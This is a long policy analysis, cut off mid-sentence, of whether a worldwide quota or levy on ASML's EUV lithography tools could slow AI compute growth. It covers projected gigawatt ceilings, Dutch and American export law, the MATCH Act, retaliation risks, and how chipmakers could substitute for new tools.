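In the formula, inelastic demand means a large V, which by itself favours a tax, because a quota set too low deprives buyers of compute they value very highly. This partly undercuts the idea that inelastic demand favours a quota. The case for a quota therefore needs harm to rise steeply as compute grows. Someone who believes that AI becomes uncontrollable beyond a certain amount of compute has a good reason to fix the quantity if they know roughly where that point is. If it could lie anywhere between 50 and 500 gigawatts a year, each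 extra gigawatt adds about the same risk, so the expected harm rises steadily and the argument for a quota is much weaker.

Economists often prefer a tax to a quota for carbon dioxide because one year's emissions add so little to the stock in the atmosphere that the harm per tonne hardly changes within the year. By contrast, if the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, that year's additions made up two-thirds of the total by December. An error in how much is added in a single year could therefore matter a great deal, which strengthens the case for a quota.

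Weitzman's comparison is less useful to a government that has already agreed on a ceiling, for example in a treaty. The government then needs a policy that meets that ceiling, and the quota does so if chipmakers can't replace the tools.

### How much compute a quota would leave

Patel calculated that the industry could make at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030. This assumes that shipments grow from 70 tools a year to 100, bringing the installed fleet to about 700, and that all of the tools make only AI chips. Halving shipments from 2026 onwards would have left enough tools for about 140 gigawatts a year, and stopping them would have left only enough for the 70 to 85 gigawatts that the fleet could already supply.

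A quota can no longer start in early 2026. ASML's shipments this year bring the fleet to about 340 tools, enough for 97 gigawatts, and it now plans to ship about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. The table below uses those plans and assumes shipments then stay at 110 a year. Each ceiling is based on the tools in place at the start of the year and assumes that all of them are used for AI.

| Year | Ceiling as ASML plans | Ceiling if shipments halve from 2027 | Ceiling if shipments stop in 2027 | AI demand growing 1.8-fold a year | AI demand growing 2.5-fold a year |
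|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 97 GW | 97 GW | 97 GW | 36 GW | 50 GW |
| 2028 | 121 GW | 109 GW | 97 GW | 65 GW | 125 GW |
| 2029 | 153 GW | 125 GW | 97 GW | 117 GW | 313 GW |
| 2030 | 184 GW | 141 GW | 97 GW | 210 GW | 781 GW |

Both demand columns start from the roughly 20 gigawatts that Patel expected America to add in 2026. The world figure is higher, so the limits would bind somewhat earlier than the table suggests. Epoch AI's figure for growth in computing power is 2.5-fold a year. If new chips do 40% more computing per watt each year, the same growth needs only 1.8 times as many gigawatts each year.

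If AI companies' demand grows at the slower rate, a complete stop to tool shipments would begin to limit AI computing power in 2029, and halving shipments would do so in 2030. At the faster rate, AI companies would want more in 2028 than the whole fleet of tools could supply, even without a quota. If phones, personal computers and other products kept half of the fleet's capacity, each limit would be half as high, and demand would reach it in 2027 at the faster rate and in 2028 at the slower rate.

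A quota would therefore do little for the first year or two. By 2030, halving tool shipments would lower the ceiling by 23%, and stopping them completely would lower it by 47%. A complete stop would have nearly the same effect as an annual charge of $8.4 billion on every tool, without requiring a guess at n. It would leave the industry's 2030 ceiling, measured in gigawatts, at its 2027 level, a delay of three years. A tax that doubled the price of a tool would cause a delay of two weeks.

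The ceilings would also affect what particular companies could build. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants 52 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space. Their combined 152 gigawatts a year would fit under the 2030 ceiling if ASML carries out its plans, but would far exceed the ceiling if sales stop.

These dates depend on how fast the tools work. Live in the Future assumes a faster speed, at which a gigawatt needs only 1.4 tools and the 340 existing machines could supply about 240 gigawatts a year. A complete stop would then start to limit compute in 2029 if demand grew 2.5-fold a year, or in 2031 if it grew 1.8-fold. Anyone proposing a quota would want real throughput figures from ASML or TSMC before setting its size.

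Stopping tool sales also would not come close to halting AI. The existing tools could still make up to 97 gigawatts of chips every year, nearly five times what America added in 2026. Chips would also keep improving, and at 40% a year, the computing power added annually would still double about every two years. To halt AI, as Krueger wants, governments would have to close factories or limit the output of the installed tools.

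### Are tools the scarcest input?

A quota on tools lowers AI computing power only when tools are the scarcest input, and in 2026 they probably aren't. According to Patel, the main shortage has moved from advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory in one unit, to power and data centres, and then to chips. Patel expects it to reach ASML's lithography tools by 2028 or 2029, largely because tool supply is the slowest to expand. Amazon has built a data centre in eight months, while a chip factory takes two or three years, and the suppliers behind EUV tools need longer still to expand. Companies along the supply chain have also ordered less than their customers said they needed, because earlier booms ended badly for them.

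ASML now plans to expand faster than Patel assumed, which would add about 40 tools, or 7%, to Patel's projected fleet by the start of 2030. With demand growing 1.8-fold or more a year, the extra tools would postpone a shortage by five or six weeks at most.

Prices give only a rough idea of which input is short. Patel reports that AI labs have signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for Nvidia's H100, an older chip that costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. This is good evidence that compute is scarce, but it doesn't show which input is causing the scarcity. Memory makers have raised their prices steeply while TSMC has not, which suggests that memory is the short input. Yet TSMC and ASML have both charged less than they could, so a low price for wafers or tools doesn't prove that they are plentiful.

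It would be more useful to look at what is waiting for what:

- If power or buildings are the limit, finished chips sit in storage.
- If packaging is the limit, processors pile up between the chip factory and the packaging plant.
- If memory is the limit, processors wait for memory chips.
- If factory space is the limit, chipmakers ask ASML to delay deliveries.
- If EUV tools are the limit, cleanrooms stand ready with no tools to put in them, and etching and deposition machines have idle time while every EUV tool runs around the clock.

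DRAM takes about two-fifths of the EUV exposures needed for a gigawatt of AI computing power, so a memory shortage could come from a shortage of EUV tools. That would be the case if SK Hynix and Micron have room for more tools but can't get them, and a quota would then make the memory shortage worse.

The evidence in 2026 is mixed on whether a shortage of chips or of buildings is holding back computing power. Patel says that data centre delays have held up several cloud companies, which suggests that buildings still limit some of them. But Google can't get enough of its own chips made and has had to fill some data centres with Nvidia's, so it is short of chips and has buildings to spare. The best evidence that tools limit chipmaking is ASML's long order book. Chipmakers may have ordered more tools than they need to keep a place in the queue, but many presumably have factories planned for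 the machines due in 2027, so a quota that started that year would leave some factory space empty.

### What the quota would have to count

The simplest quota would count new tools, but it would become less effective as the tools improved, since 55 of ASML's current machines do the work of about 77 of the previous model. Upgrades to installed machines would weaken it too. If they raised the fleet's throughput by 20%, the 340 existing tools would print as much as 408 do today, giving chipmakers the equivalent of nearly a year's shipments without buying a machine. High-NA tools need separate treatment, because one of their exposures can replace several on a standard tool.

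AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese chipmakers have been upgrading older ASML machines to make 7 nm chips. A limit on sales alone would not have prevented this.

A quota on exposures would avoid these problems, but someone would have to read the counts from several hundred machines in factories whose owners closely guard their production data. PauseAI says that ASML has already installed remote shutdown capabilities in its tools. If so, metering them is probably feasible, though chipmakers would have to accept it. Even this quota would restrict computing power less over time, because each new generation of chips provides more computing power per wafer.

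Of these measures, only a limit on servicing could take effect quickly. Installed tools would keep running after an export ban, but they must need some maintenance and parts from ASML, according to the LessWrong post. If a limit on servicing cut the share of time that tools run from 90%, Patel's figure, to 60%, the ceiling for the existing fleet would fall from 97 gigawatts a year to about 65. It is unclear how quickly tools would deteriorate without ASML's engineers, and a chipmaker that saw the restriction coming would stock up on parts.

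Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* describes the MATCH Act, an American bill introduced in April 2026 that would ban both the sale and the servicing of advanced machines for Chinese chipmakers. A worldwide quota could use similar rules, but it would have to apply them to TSMC, Samsung and Intel as well.

### The drawbacks of limiting compute

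In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, the owner of a chip can deny others its use, computing power is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. They give EUV lithography as one example of this concentration. They list "changing the overall pace of AI progress" as one possible use of this control, alongside steering compute towards beneficial projects and redistributing it between countries. They don't recommend a particular policy, and they say they disagree among themselves about which of these uses would be desirable.

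Sastry and colleagues list several risks that apply to a tool quota. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Patel says an H100 can produce more output with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4, although GPT-5.4 is a far better model. A quota would not restrict this progress, and by making compute scarce it would give companies more reason to pursue it. Some dangerous systems, such as specialised military ones, need little compute. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls encourage evasion, lead countries to build separate supply chains, and can concentrate power. A quota on new tools would favour companies that already own many, while a newcomer such as Terafab might get none.

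A tool quota would pose little risk to privacy because it involves only machines in chip factories, whereas some forms of compute regulation require an inspector to monitor what runs on a chip.

A tool quota would conflict with the first safeguard Sastry and colleagues recommend, which is to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from the rules. A limit on EUV tools would also apply to phone and laptop chips. If AI companies outbid phone makers for the remaining capacity, buyers of phones and computers would face the shortage first. To protect those buyers, a government would have to reserve part of each factory's output for non-AI chips and check what every wafer was for, so it would still have to track chips.

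## The case that restrictions would not hold

A quota on lithography tools slows AI only if some government has the power to impose it and keeps it in place under pressure. ASML's managers, the Dutch government and several people who write about the industry have given reasons to doubt that a government could do both. Most of their arguments come from the dispute over sales to China, so only some of them apply to a worldwide quota.

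### Who has authority over ASML's sales

ASML needs Dutch export licences under the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The regulation's common list of items that need an export licence includes EUV tools. Each member state issues its own licences and may require them for other items on public security grounds. OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023) describes how the Netherlands extended its restrictions to more chipmaking equipment on 1 September 2023.

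The United States can reach the same tools from abroad. Its foreign direct product rule lets it control goods that companies in other countries make with American technology or software, and a related rule covers foreign goods with American parts in them. ASML is very exposed to both. As Tech Policy Press points out, an ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American company Cymer, builds the light source for its machines. American officials could in principle stop the production of EUV tools without Dutch consent, by refusing to let light sources leave California. They could also fine a toolmaker that broke their rules, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

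The Dutch government cannot make a comparable threat in return. Less than 1% of ASML's revenue comes from Europe, and Tech Policy Press argues that the Netherlands has only ever restricted the company under American pressure. One case supports this claim. Reuters reported that the Dutch government extended its licensing to two older DUV immersion tools, the 1970i and 1980i, a year after the United States had restricted them on its own authority. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, published by IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, adds that the US government made its support for Ukraine part of the negotiation during the 2023 talks.

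Existing law restricts taxes on exporting the tools. The Netherlands could not impose one by itself, because only the EU as a whole can set customs duties, and the US Constitution forbids export taxes. An annual charge on tools in use would be easier, because the country where a factory stands could collect it like any other tax. But Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan would all have to adopt it, and any that refused would attract new factories. A government can also make payment a condition of a licence. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch news site IO+, reports that the United States let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds.

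### Could export law limit sales to allies?

American export law allows controls for national security and foreign policy reasons, which are broad enough to cover friendly countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration used this law to cap the number of AI chips that most countries could import. The rule is the nearest precedent for a quota under export law, but it exempted 18 close partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so it did not limit the countries that buy nearly all EUV tools. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

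The EU's export rules are poorly suited to enforcing a worldwide limit. Most exports of listed goods to the United States and Japan are covered by a standing general licence. That licence doesn't cover Taiwan, so the Dutch government already decides whether TSMC gets its tools. It has to weigh how the buyer will use the goods, the risk that they end up elsewhere, and Dutch foreign and security policy. Refusing TSMC because the world is making too many AI chips would be hard to justify on those grounds, and ASML could challenge the refusal in court. Export licences also don't apply to sales within the EU, so they couldn't limit sales to Intel's factory in Ireland.

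World trade rules generally forbid export quotas, but they permit export taxes and make an exception for essential security interests. A government could refuse particular sales under existing law, but a lasting limit on sales to allies would probably need new legislation or a treaty. Van Gerven, who favours a treaty, questions whether governments are willing to try to oversee AI.

### The MATCH Act

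The most ambitious attempt to extend tool restrictions is a US Senate bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It would apply to "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China and Russia, and would not limit sales to allies.

American officials had been asking for years for much of what it contains. Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration was already pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing machines in China, where American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced factories. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that a year later Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, complained that allies were "backfilling", or selling what American companies could not, and threatened that the United States would act alone.

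The bill would set a deadline for that threat. Within 150 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments would have to certify, for each allied country that makes the tools, either that the country has matched the American controls or that diplomacy has failed. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the Netherlands would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension.

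If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to take control of the ally's exports. It would refuse licences to sell the listed tools anywhere in China, except to factories that foreign companies already own there. It would also refuse licences to service machines at listed Chinese factories. Factories owned by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC would all be listed, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who is the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate. American jurisdiction would extend to foreign products with any American content, including nearly everything ASML builds.

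Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that an amendment removed a blanket ban on one type of etching machine but kept the core of the bill. By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one is much more likely to pass than a standalone bill.

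The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took the government's concerns to Washington in June. In November the foreign ministry publicly rejected the bill, calling measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, promised during a visit to Beijing to work against its passage (The News International, 2026, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions go "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

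The Dutch government accepts export controls in principle, but it wants to decide on licences case by case and coordinate with other countries voluntarily, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It also has money at stake. The same article cites a warning from Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, that a full ban on servicing in China could cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15%. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be nearly €5 billion, several times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that ASML is usually said to earn from servicing there. Dassen's figure presumably includes lost sales of new machines, which Chinese customers would stop buying if nobody could maintain them. Other chipmakers would probably buy some of those machines while ASML's order book is full.

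The bill's prospects became harder to judge in December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. It also reports that negotiators softened the servicing rule, so that ASML would need American permission rather than face an outright ban. The April text already required a licence but included an instruction to refuse every one, so the change presumably removes that instruction.

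Then a Democratic senator, Ruben Gallego, called the bill too broad and said it might be left out of the defence bill and delayed until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week for two days of talks. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had backed the Dutch position a few days earlier, saying that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Gallego still expects enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

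### Would the restricting country face retaliation?

China has the means to retaliate. IO+ reported in October that observers expected China to restrict exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States. Under decrees China adopted this year, a foreign company also risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML could then be unable to obey American law without breaking Chinese law.

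The Netherlands has given way to this kind of pressure once before. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers warned that they would run out of simple chips, and in November the government suspended the order.

ChinaTalk expects China to respond more mildly to the MATCH Act because it would come from Congress, so American negotiators could say they had no power to change it. It cites the Jackson-Vanik amendment, with which Congress denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, supposedly with little backlash. This example is doubtful because the Soviet government rejected its trade agreement with the United States within two weeks of the amendment becoming law. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that China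 may not care which branch of government is responsible.

Allies can retaliate too. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume, and a few months later Reagan withdrew the sanctions. ChinaTalk expects the MATCH Act to go better because the Dutch and Japanese governments have had years of warning, and because losing sales in China would harm particular companies, whereas European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply. So far the Dutch government has lobbied hard but hasn't threatened countermeasures, which fits this view.

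A worldwide quota on EUV tools would give China much less reason to retaliate than the MATCH Act does. China can't buy EUV tools anyway, so it would lose nothing, while its competitors would get fewer. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have the most to lose. If the Netherlands imposed a quota alone, the United States would gain nothing by withholding light sources, because that would make the tools even scarcer. To pressure the Netherlands, it could instead use tariffs or, if IEP@BU is right about 2023, its support for Ukraine as leverage.

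### Would ending service give away the machines' secrets?

A ban on servicing could hurt Chinese chipmakers far sooner than a ban on sales. Toolmakers keep full-time staff in their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the tools would stop working within a year without ASML's help, while IO+ estimates that the share of usable chips would start to decline after 12 to 18 months.

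In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), an engineer with 30 years' experience in the field, thinks that ending service would help China in the long run. About 350 of ASML's immersion scanners, worth over $25 billion, are working there. If ASML had to abandon them, a Chinese toolmaker could take over the maintenance and copy them part by part. It could also collect the operating data that ASML relies on to improve its designs, which even the factories that own the scanners can't see. With that data, @lithos_graphein argues, China could build its own immersion tools, and the export controls would become irrelevant.

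The worry about copying parts is less convincing than the worry about data. The scanners are already in China, and a chipmaker willing to lose one could have taken it apart years ago. Data from hundreds of machines in production would be new, though it is unclear how much a Chinese company could extract without ASML's software.

ChinaTalk agrees that the machines would not all stop. Most of the engineers who service them are Chinese, and would stay and work for someone else at higher pay. Spare parts would be harder to find, especially the lasers in DUV tools, which wear out. ASML's Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supply these lasers now, and a Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to take over as supplier. But ChinaTalk considers lithography the area where Chinese substitutes are weakest, so if the scanners failed, China might be unable to make advanced chips for some years.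 Under the softened version of the bill, American officials could permit enough servicing to keep ASML in the factories and in control of the data, while refusing help with the most advanced production.

A government that limited the servicing of lithography tools to get faster results would give TSMC and Samsung a strong reason to learn to maintain the tools themselves. A worldwide quota could avoid this problem by limiting only new tools, but it would then act slowly.

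### Would a restriction pay for a rival toolmaker?

According to Stanciuc, Dassen argued in October that limiting ASML's sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but the reasoning is sound, if incomplete. A new toolmaker needs customers who will put up with its early machines, and a Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to do so.

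@lithos_graphein says Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, but Nikon can't get them into advanced factories because technical quality alone doesn't win customers. By the same argument, selling China some immersion scanners would keep Chinese toolmakers out of the market too, and the chips China makes with those scanners would gradually become obsolete.

John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee and sponsors the MATCH Act, believes that China will build its own industry whatever ASML sells. He expects it to use ASML's machines to do so and eventually "push ASML and others out of the market". The Chinese government may well fund a domestic toolmaker with or without a ban, but a ban would also give that toolmaker a large group of chipmakers with no alternative, which subsidies can't easily provide.

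A worldwide quota would create a much larger reward for building rival tools, and not only in China. If a quota halved the number of tools and chipmakers had no substitute, the use of each tool would become worth about 25 times as much. Nikon, or a new company with American money behind it, would then have a strong reason to try to make EUV tools. A quota would therefore have to cover all toolmakers, including future ones. So would a levy, because an untaxed competitor could charge almost as much as a taxed tool costs. ASML needed about two decades to take EUV from early research to volume production, so a rival starting from nothing would be unlikely to matter before 2030.

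### If the toolmaking countries act together

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that a joint rule would answer much of this, because if the Dutch, Japanese and American governments all refused a customer, it could not buy an EUV tool or an advanced DUV immersion tool from anyone else. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, supports the bill because it would close the gaps between allies' controls. Joint action would also stop Nikon from taking ASML's customers, and China would have to spread its retaliation over three countries.

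Enforcement looks feasible, at least for EUV tools. Tech Policy Press reports that in July 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that an EUV tool may have reached China. ASML denied this and said it can account for every installed machine through remote monitoring.

However, a joint rule does not weaken the argument about rivals, because the more completely foreign suppliers refuse to sell to a country, the more valuable a domestic toolmaker is to it.

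The same three governments could enforce a worldwide quota, but only if they wanted one. According to the Senate's text, the MATCH Act rests on the belief that "protecting America’s semiconductor advantage is essential to national security". A worldwide quota would instead require the United States to limit Intel, Nvidia and Terafab, and Japan to limit its own chipmakers. Taiwan and South Korea would lose the most from the quota and could not use tool exports to influence it. China would also have to join, because otherwise the other countries would have good reason to abandon the quota once Chinese toolmakers began to catch up.

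## How far chipmakers can do without new tools

Even a quota that every government enforced would slow AI only if chipmakers needed new EUV tools to make more AI chips. They have other options, such as taking capacity from phone chips, running installed tools faster or going back to DUV. How easily these options can replace new tools (the elasticity of substitution) determines whether halving the number of tools would cut compute by half or by a few per cent.

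An EUV exposure currently costs a chipmaker about $95 before servicing. Repaying a $340 million tool over ten years at 10% interest takes about $56 million a year, and at Patel's speed the tool makes 590,000 exposures a year. A levy that doubled the tool's price would make it worth spending up to another $95 to avoid an exposure. A quota can raise the value of an exposure much more. Without substitutes, that value would rise by about $1,700 if the number of tools fell by 10%, and by about $14,000 if it fell by half. An alternative that costs $1,000 for each exposure saved would therefore be far too expensive under the levy but cheap under a strict quota.

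### Taking capacity from phones and personal computers

The quickest way to make more AI chips is to use wafers that would have gone into phones and personal computers. TSMC makes phone and AI processors with the same generation of equipment, so a switch takes little longer than the few months a wafer spends in the factory. Patel thinks almost no wafers are left to switch, and points out that Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

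But the largest customer can still use a minority of the capacity. By Patel's figures, the 20 gigawatts that America was due to add in 2026 need 70 EUV tools, about a quarter of the 250 to 300 then installed. If the rest of the world added half as much as America, AI would use 105 tools, or just under two-fifths. Smartphones still brought in nearly 30% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. Patel also said that consumer devices take more than half of all memory. He expected smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027 as memory prices rose. So a good deal of memory, at least, is still moving to AI.

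Not every other tool could switch, because some are old and slow, some are in development lines, and some belong to Intel and Samsung, which have won fewer orders for AI processors. The fall in phone sales will also free proportionally less EUV capacity. Patel expects most of the fall to be in cheap and mid-range phones, and many of their processors come from factories without EUV. The claim that no capacity is left to move may be right for TSMC's 3 nm lines, but it looks wrong for all installed EUV tools taken together.

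AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips to move data faster. A wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte of HBM takes three or four gigabytes away from other devices. People who buy phones and computers bear the cost. Patel estimated that an iPhone contains 12 gigabytes of memory, and that the rise in memory prices from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12 adds $100 to the phone's cost.

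Chipmakers can make more AI chips without new tools by switching existing ones from other chips. If the share of lithography tools used for AI chips rose from about two-fifths to four-fifths, output of AI chips could double. AI companies would then reach a quota's ceilings sooner, but the ceilings wouldn't rise, because they were calculated as if every tool made AI chips.

### Faster light sources and upgrades

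ASML has shown in tests that its EUV light source can run at 1,000 watts instead of 600. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, this would let a tool print 330 wafers an hour by 2030, about 50% more than the current model. The new source fires at 100,000 tin droplets a second, twice as many as before, and hits each one three times instead of twice. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, reports that throughput should eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

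The gain could be larger in practice than in the catalogue, because a tool's speed on high-dose layers rises almost in proportion to the power of its light source, and going from 600 watts to 1,000 increases that power by two-thirds. To use all the extra power, the scanner must be able to withstand it and move its masks faster, according to heise online.

How well a quota on new tools would work depends heavily on whether ASML can fit the new light source to machines already in factories. TechSpot reports that Michael Purvis, who leads ASML's work on the source, called the advance compatible with the company's existing hardware architecture. But ASML told heise online that it could not yet confirm that upgrades would be possible. Both statements can be true, since a part may fit the current design but not a tool built in 2020.

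If ASML could upgrade all 340 tools that it will have installed by the end of 2026, and each became 50% faster, the fleet's maximum supply would rise from 97 gigawatts a year to about 145. If ASML could upgrade only the newer half, the maximum would rise to about 121. If it could upgrade none of them, only new tools would be faster, and a halved quota of 55 tools a year would still add as much capacity as about 83 of today's tools.

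Chipmakers are already buying many smaller upgrades. ASML's service and upgrade sales were €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost €300 million above its forecast. The difference came mainly from additional upgrades, according to Statementdog's transcript. *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (trend, 2026) reports that upgrades were surprisingly strong again in the third quarter. The figures cover both DUV and EUV tools.

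### High-NA tools and larger masks

A High-NA tool prints finer lines than a standard one, so one exposure can replace several. On one metal layer, Intel replaced three standard exposures and more than 40 process steps with a single High-NA exposure, according to *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025). *The Future Of EUV* (Malik) gives the latest High-NA model a speed of 175 wafers an hour. On a layer like Intel's, it would do the work of about 2.4 standard tools running at 220 wafers an hour.

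Patel and Koch cite IBM's estimate that a High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a standard one, so it saves money only where it replaces at least three standard exposures. They find that only a few of the roughly 100 layers in Intel's next process, 14A, meet that condition.

A levy could change this calculation. Patel and Koch put the price of a High-NA tool at nearly $400 million, close to twice that of a standard tool, so a standard tool would cost about $200 million. (Patel later estimated $300 million to $400 million for a standard tool. At $200 million, a standard exposure costs closer to $55 than $95.) With tools at $400 million and $200 million, and counting only the tools, a High-NA exposure costs 2.5 times as much as a standard one, in line with IBM's estimate. A flat levy of $140 million on every tool would raise the prices to $540 million and $340 million and lower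 the ratio to 2. High-NA would then break even on layers that need two standard exposures. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect, in which a flat charge on two versions of a product makes the better one relatively cheaper. A percentage tax would leave the ratio unchanged.

The largest AI chips are a poor fit for High-NA. Its optics print finer lines but halve the area printed in one exposure. According to The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks*, an 800 square millimetre processor would need two exposures stitched together. This slows the tool and risks defects along the seam. Intel says customers can either arrange a design to fit the smaller area or use its stitching method. Intel and ASML reported no penalty from it, but Patel and Koch doubt that chip designers will accept stitching.

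ASML and TSMC agreed in September 2026 to work towards 12-inch masks instead of 6-inch ones, which would remove the seam. ASML's chief technology officer, Marco Pieters, expects the larger masks to make High-NA tools 40% more productive (Nellis, *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools*). Patel and Koch give a range of 23% to 50%. ASML (2026) plans to have a pilot line by 2031 and be ready for production by 2033. The change takes so long because the makers of masks, inspection machines and handling equipment have to rebuild products that have used the 6-inch format since the 1980s.

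TSMC plans to use High-NA in volume from 2030, with the existing masks. Its A13 process, due in 2029 and aimed mainly at AI chips, will still use standard EUV tools, according to Techzine's *TSMC* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use High-NA for memory in 2028. Chipmakers would have to buy new tools to use High-NA, so it can't help them get around a quota that covers it.

### Printing with fewer exposures

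Chipmakers can also use fewer exposures on the tools they already have. Applied Materials, a large American equipment maker, sells a machine called Sculpta that changes the shape of a pattern after the EUV tool has printed it. *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) explains how it works. The machine fires a ribbon of plasma at the wafer at an angle, which stretches holes and trenches in one direction while hardly changing their width. Two lines often need to end closer together than one exposure can print. Without Sculpta, the chipmaker prints the lines and then cuts the gap with a second exposure. With Sculpta, one exposure prints the lines with a wider gap, which the plasma then narrows.

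Applied Materials estimated that each extra EUV exposure costs $350 million in equipment for a factory starting 100,000 wafers a month, plus $70 a wafer to run. It claimed its Sculpta machine saves $250 million of the equipment cost and $50 of the running cost. With the equipment saving spread over ten years at 10% interest, the total saving is about $84 a wafer for each exposure avoided. Patel, Cozma and Ahmad were sceptical of the exact figures, but they thought the machine could eventually reduce spending on EUV by $4.5 billion a year, enough to buy about 26 EUV tools at the time.

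The method can lengthen features and bring their ends closer together, but it can't fit more lines into the same width. If it removed four of the 20 EUV exposures on a 3 nm wafer, a gigawatt of AI chips would need 220,000 fewer exposures out of 2 million, and the fleet could make about 12% more AI chips. Adoption is slow. Applied Materials began working with its first customer around 2017, and that customer's process was due to enter volume production only in late 2024 or 2025.

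To reduce the number of exposures on its 18A process, Intel has since combined pattern shaping with moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, which left more room for the signal wires on the front. The finest layer of signal wires repeats every 32 nanometres, which a standard EUV tool can print in one exposure. TSMC's finest layer repeats every 23 nanometres and needs several exposures.

A more sensitive photoresist would save tool time even if the number of exposures stayed the same. Patel and Koch expect chipmakers to adopt metal-oxide resists, which print more cleanly at a given dose, around the same time as High-NA. If such a resist cut the dose by 20%, a tool that spends nearly all its time exposing would run up to 25% faster.

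All these methods save money at today's prices, so chipmakers would adopt them even without a levy. A higher tool price would only encourage them to do so sooner and on more layers.

### Multi-patterning with DUV immersion tools

The finest lines a DUV immersion tool can print in one exposure repeat every 72 nanometres. Two interleaved exposures reduce this to 36 nanometres, three reduce it to 24, and four reduce it to 18. A layer that repeats every 30 nanometres, which EUV can print in one exposure, therefore needs at least three exposures on a DUV tool.

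Factories can avoid some of these exposures by printing one set of lines, coating their sides and then removing the originals, which leaves twice as many lines. They still need separate exposures to cut the lines to length. Every exposure also has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres, and the errors add up.

In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, count more than 80 lithography steps on a modern 7 nm chip and say that chipmakers using DUV have to do about a dozen of them two or four times. They estimate that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Their step count implies only 15% to 45% more exposures per wafer. The higher estimate makes sense if it leaves out the coarse layers, which factories print on simpler machines.

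The penalty grows with finer processes. According to the AEI report, the 5 nm process of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. (The yield is the share of chips that work.) The report doesn't make clear whether the extra cost already includes the poor yield, and the answer matters a great deal:

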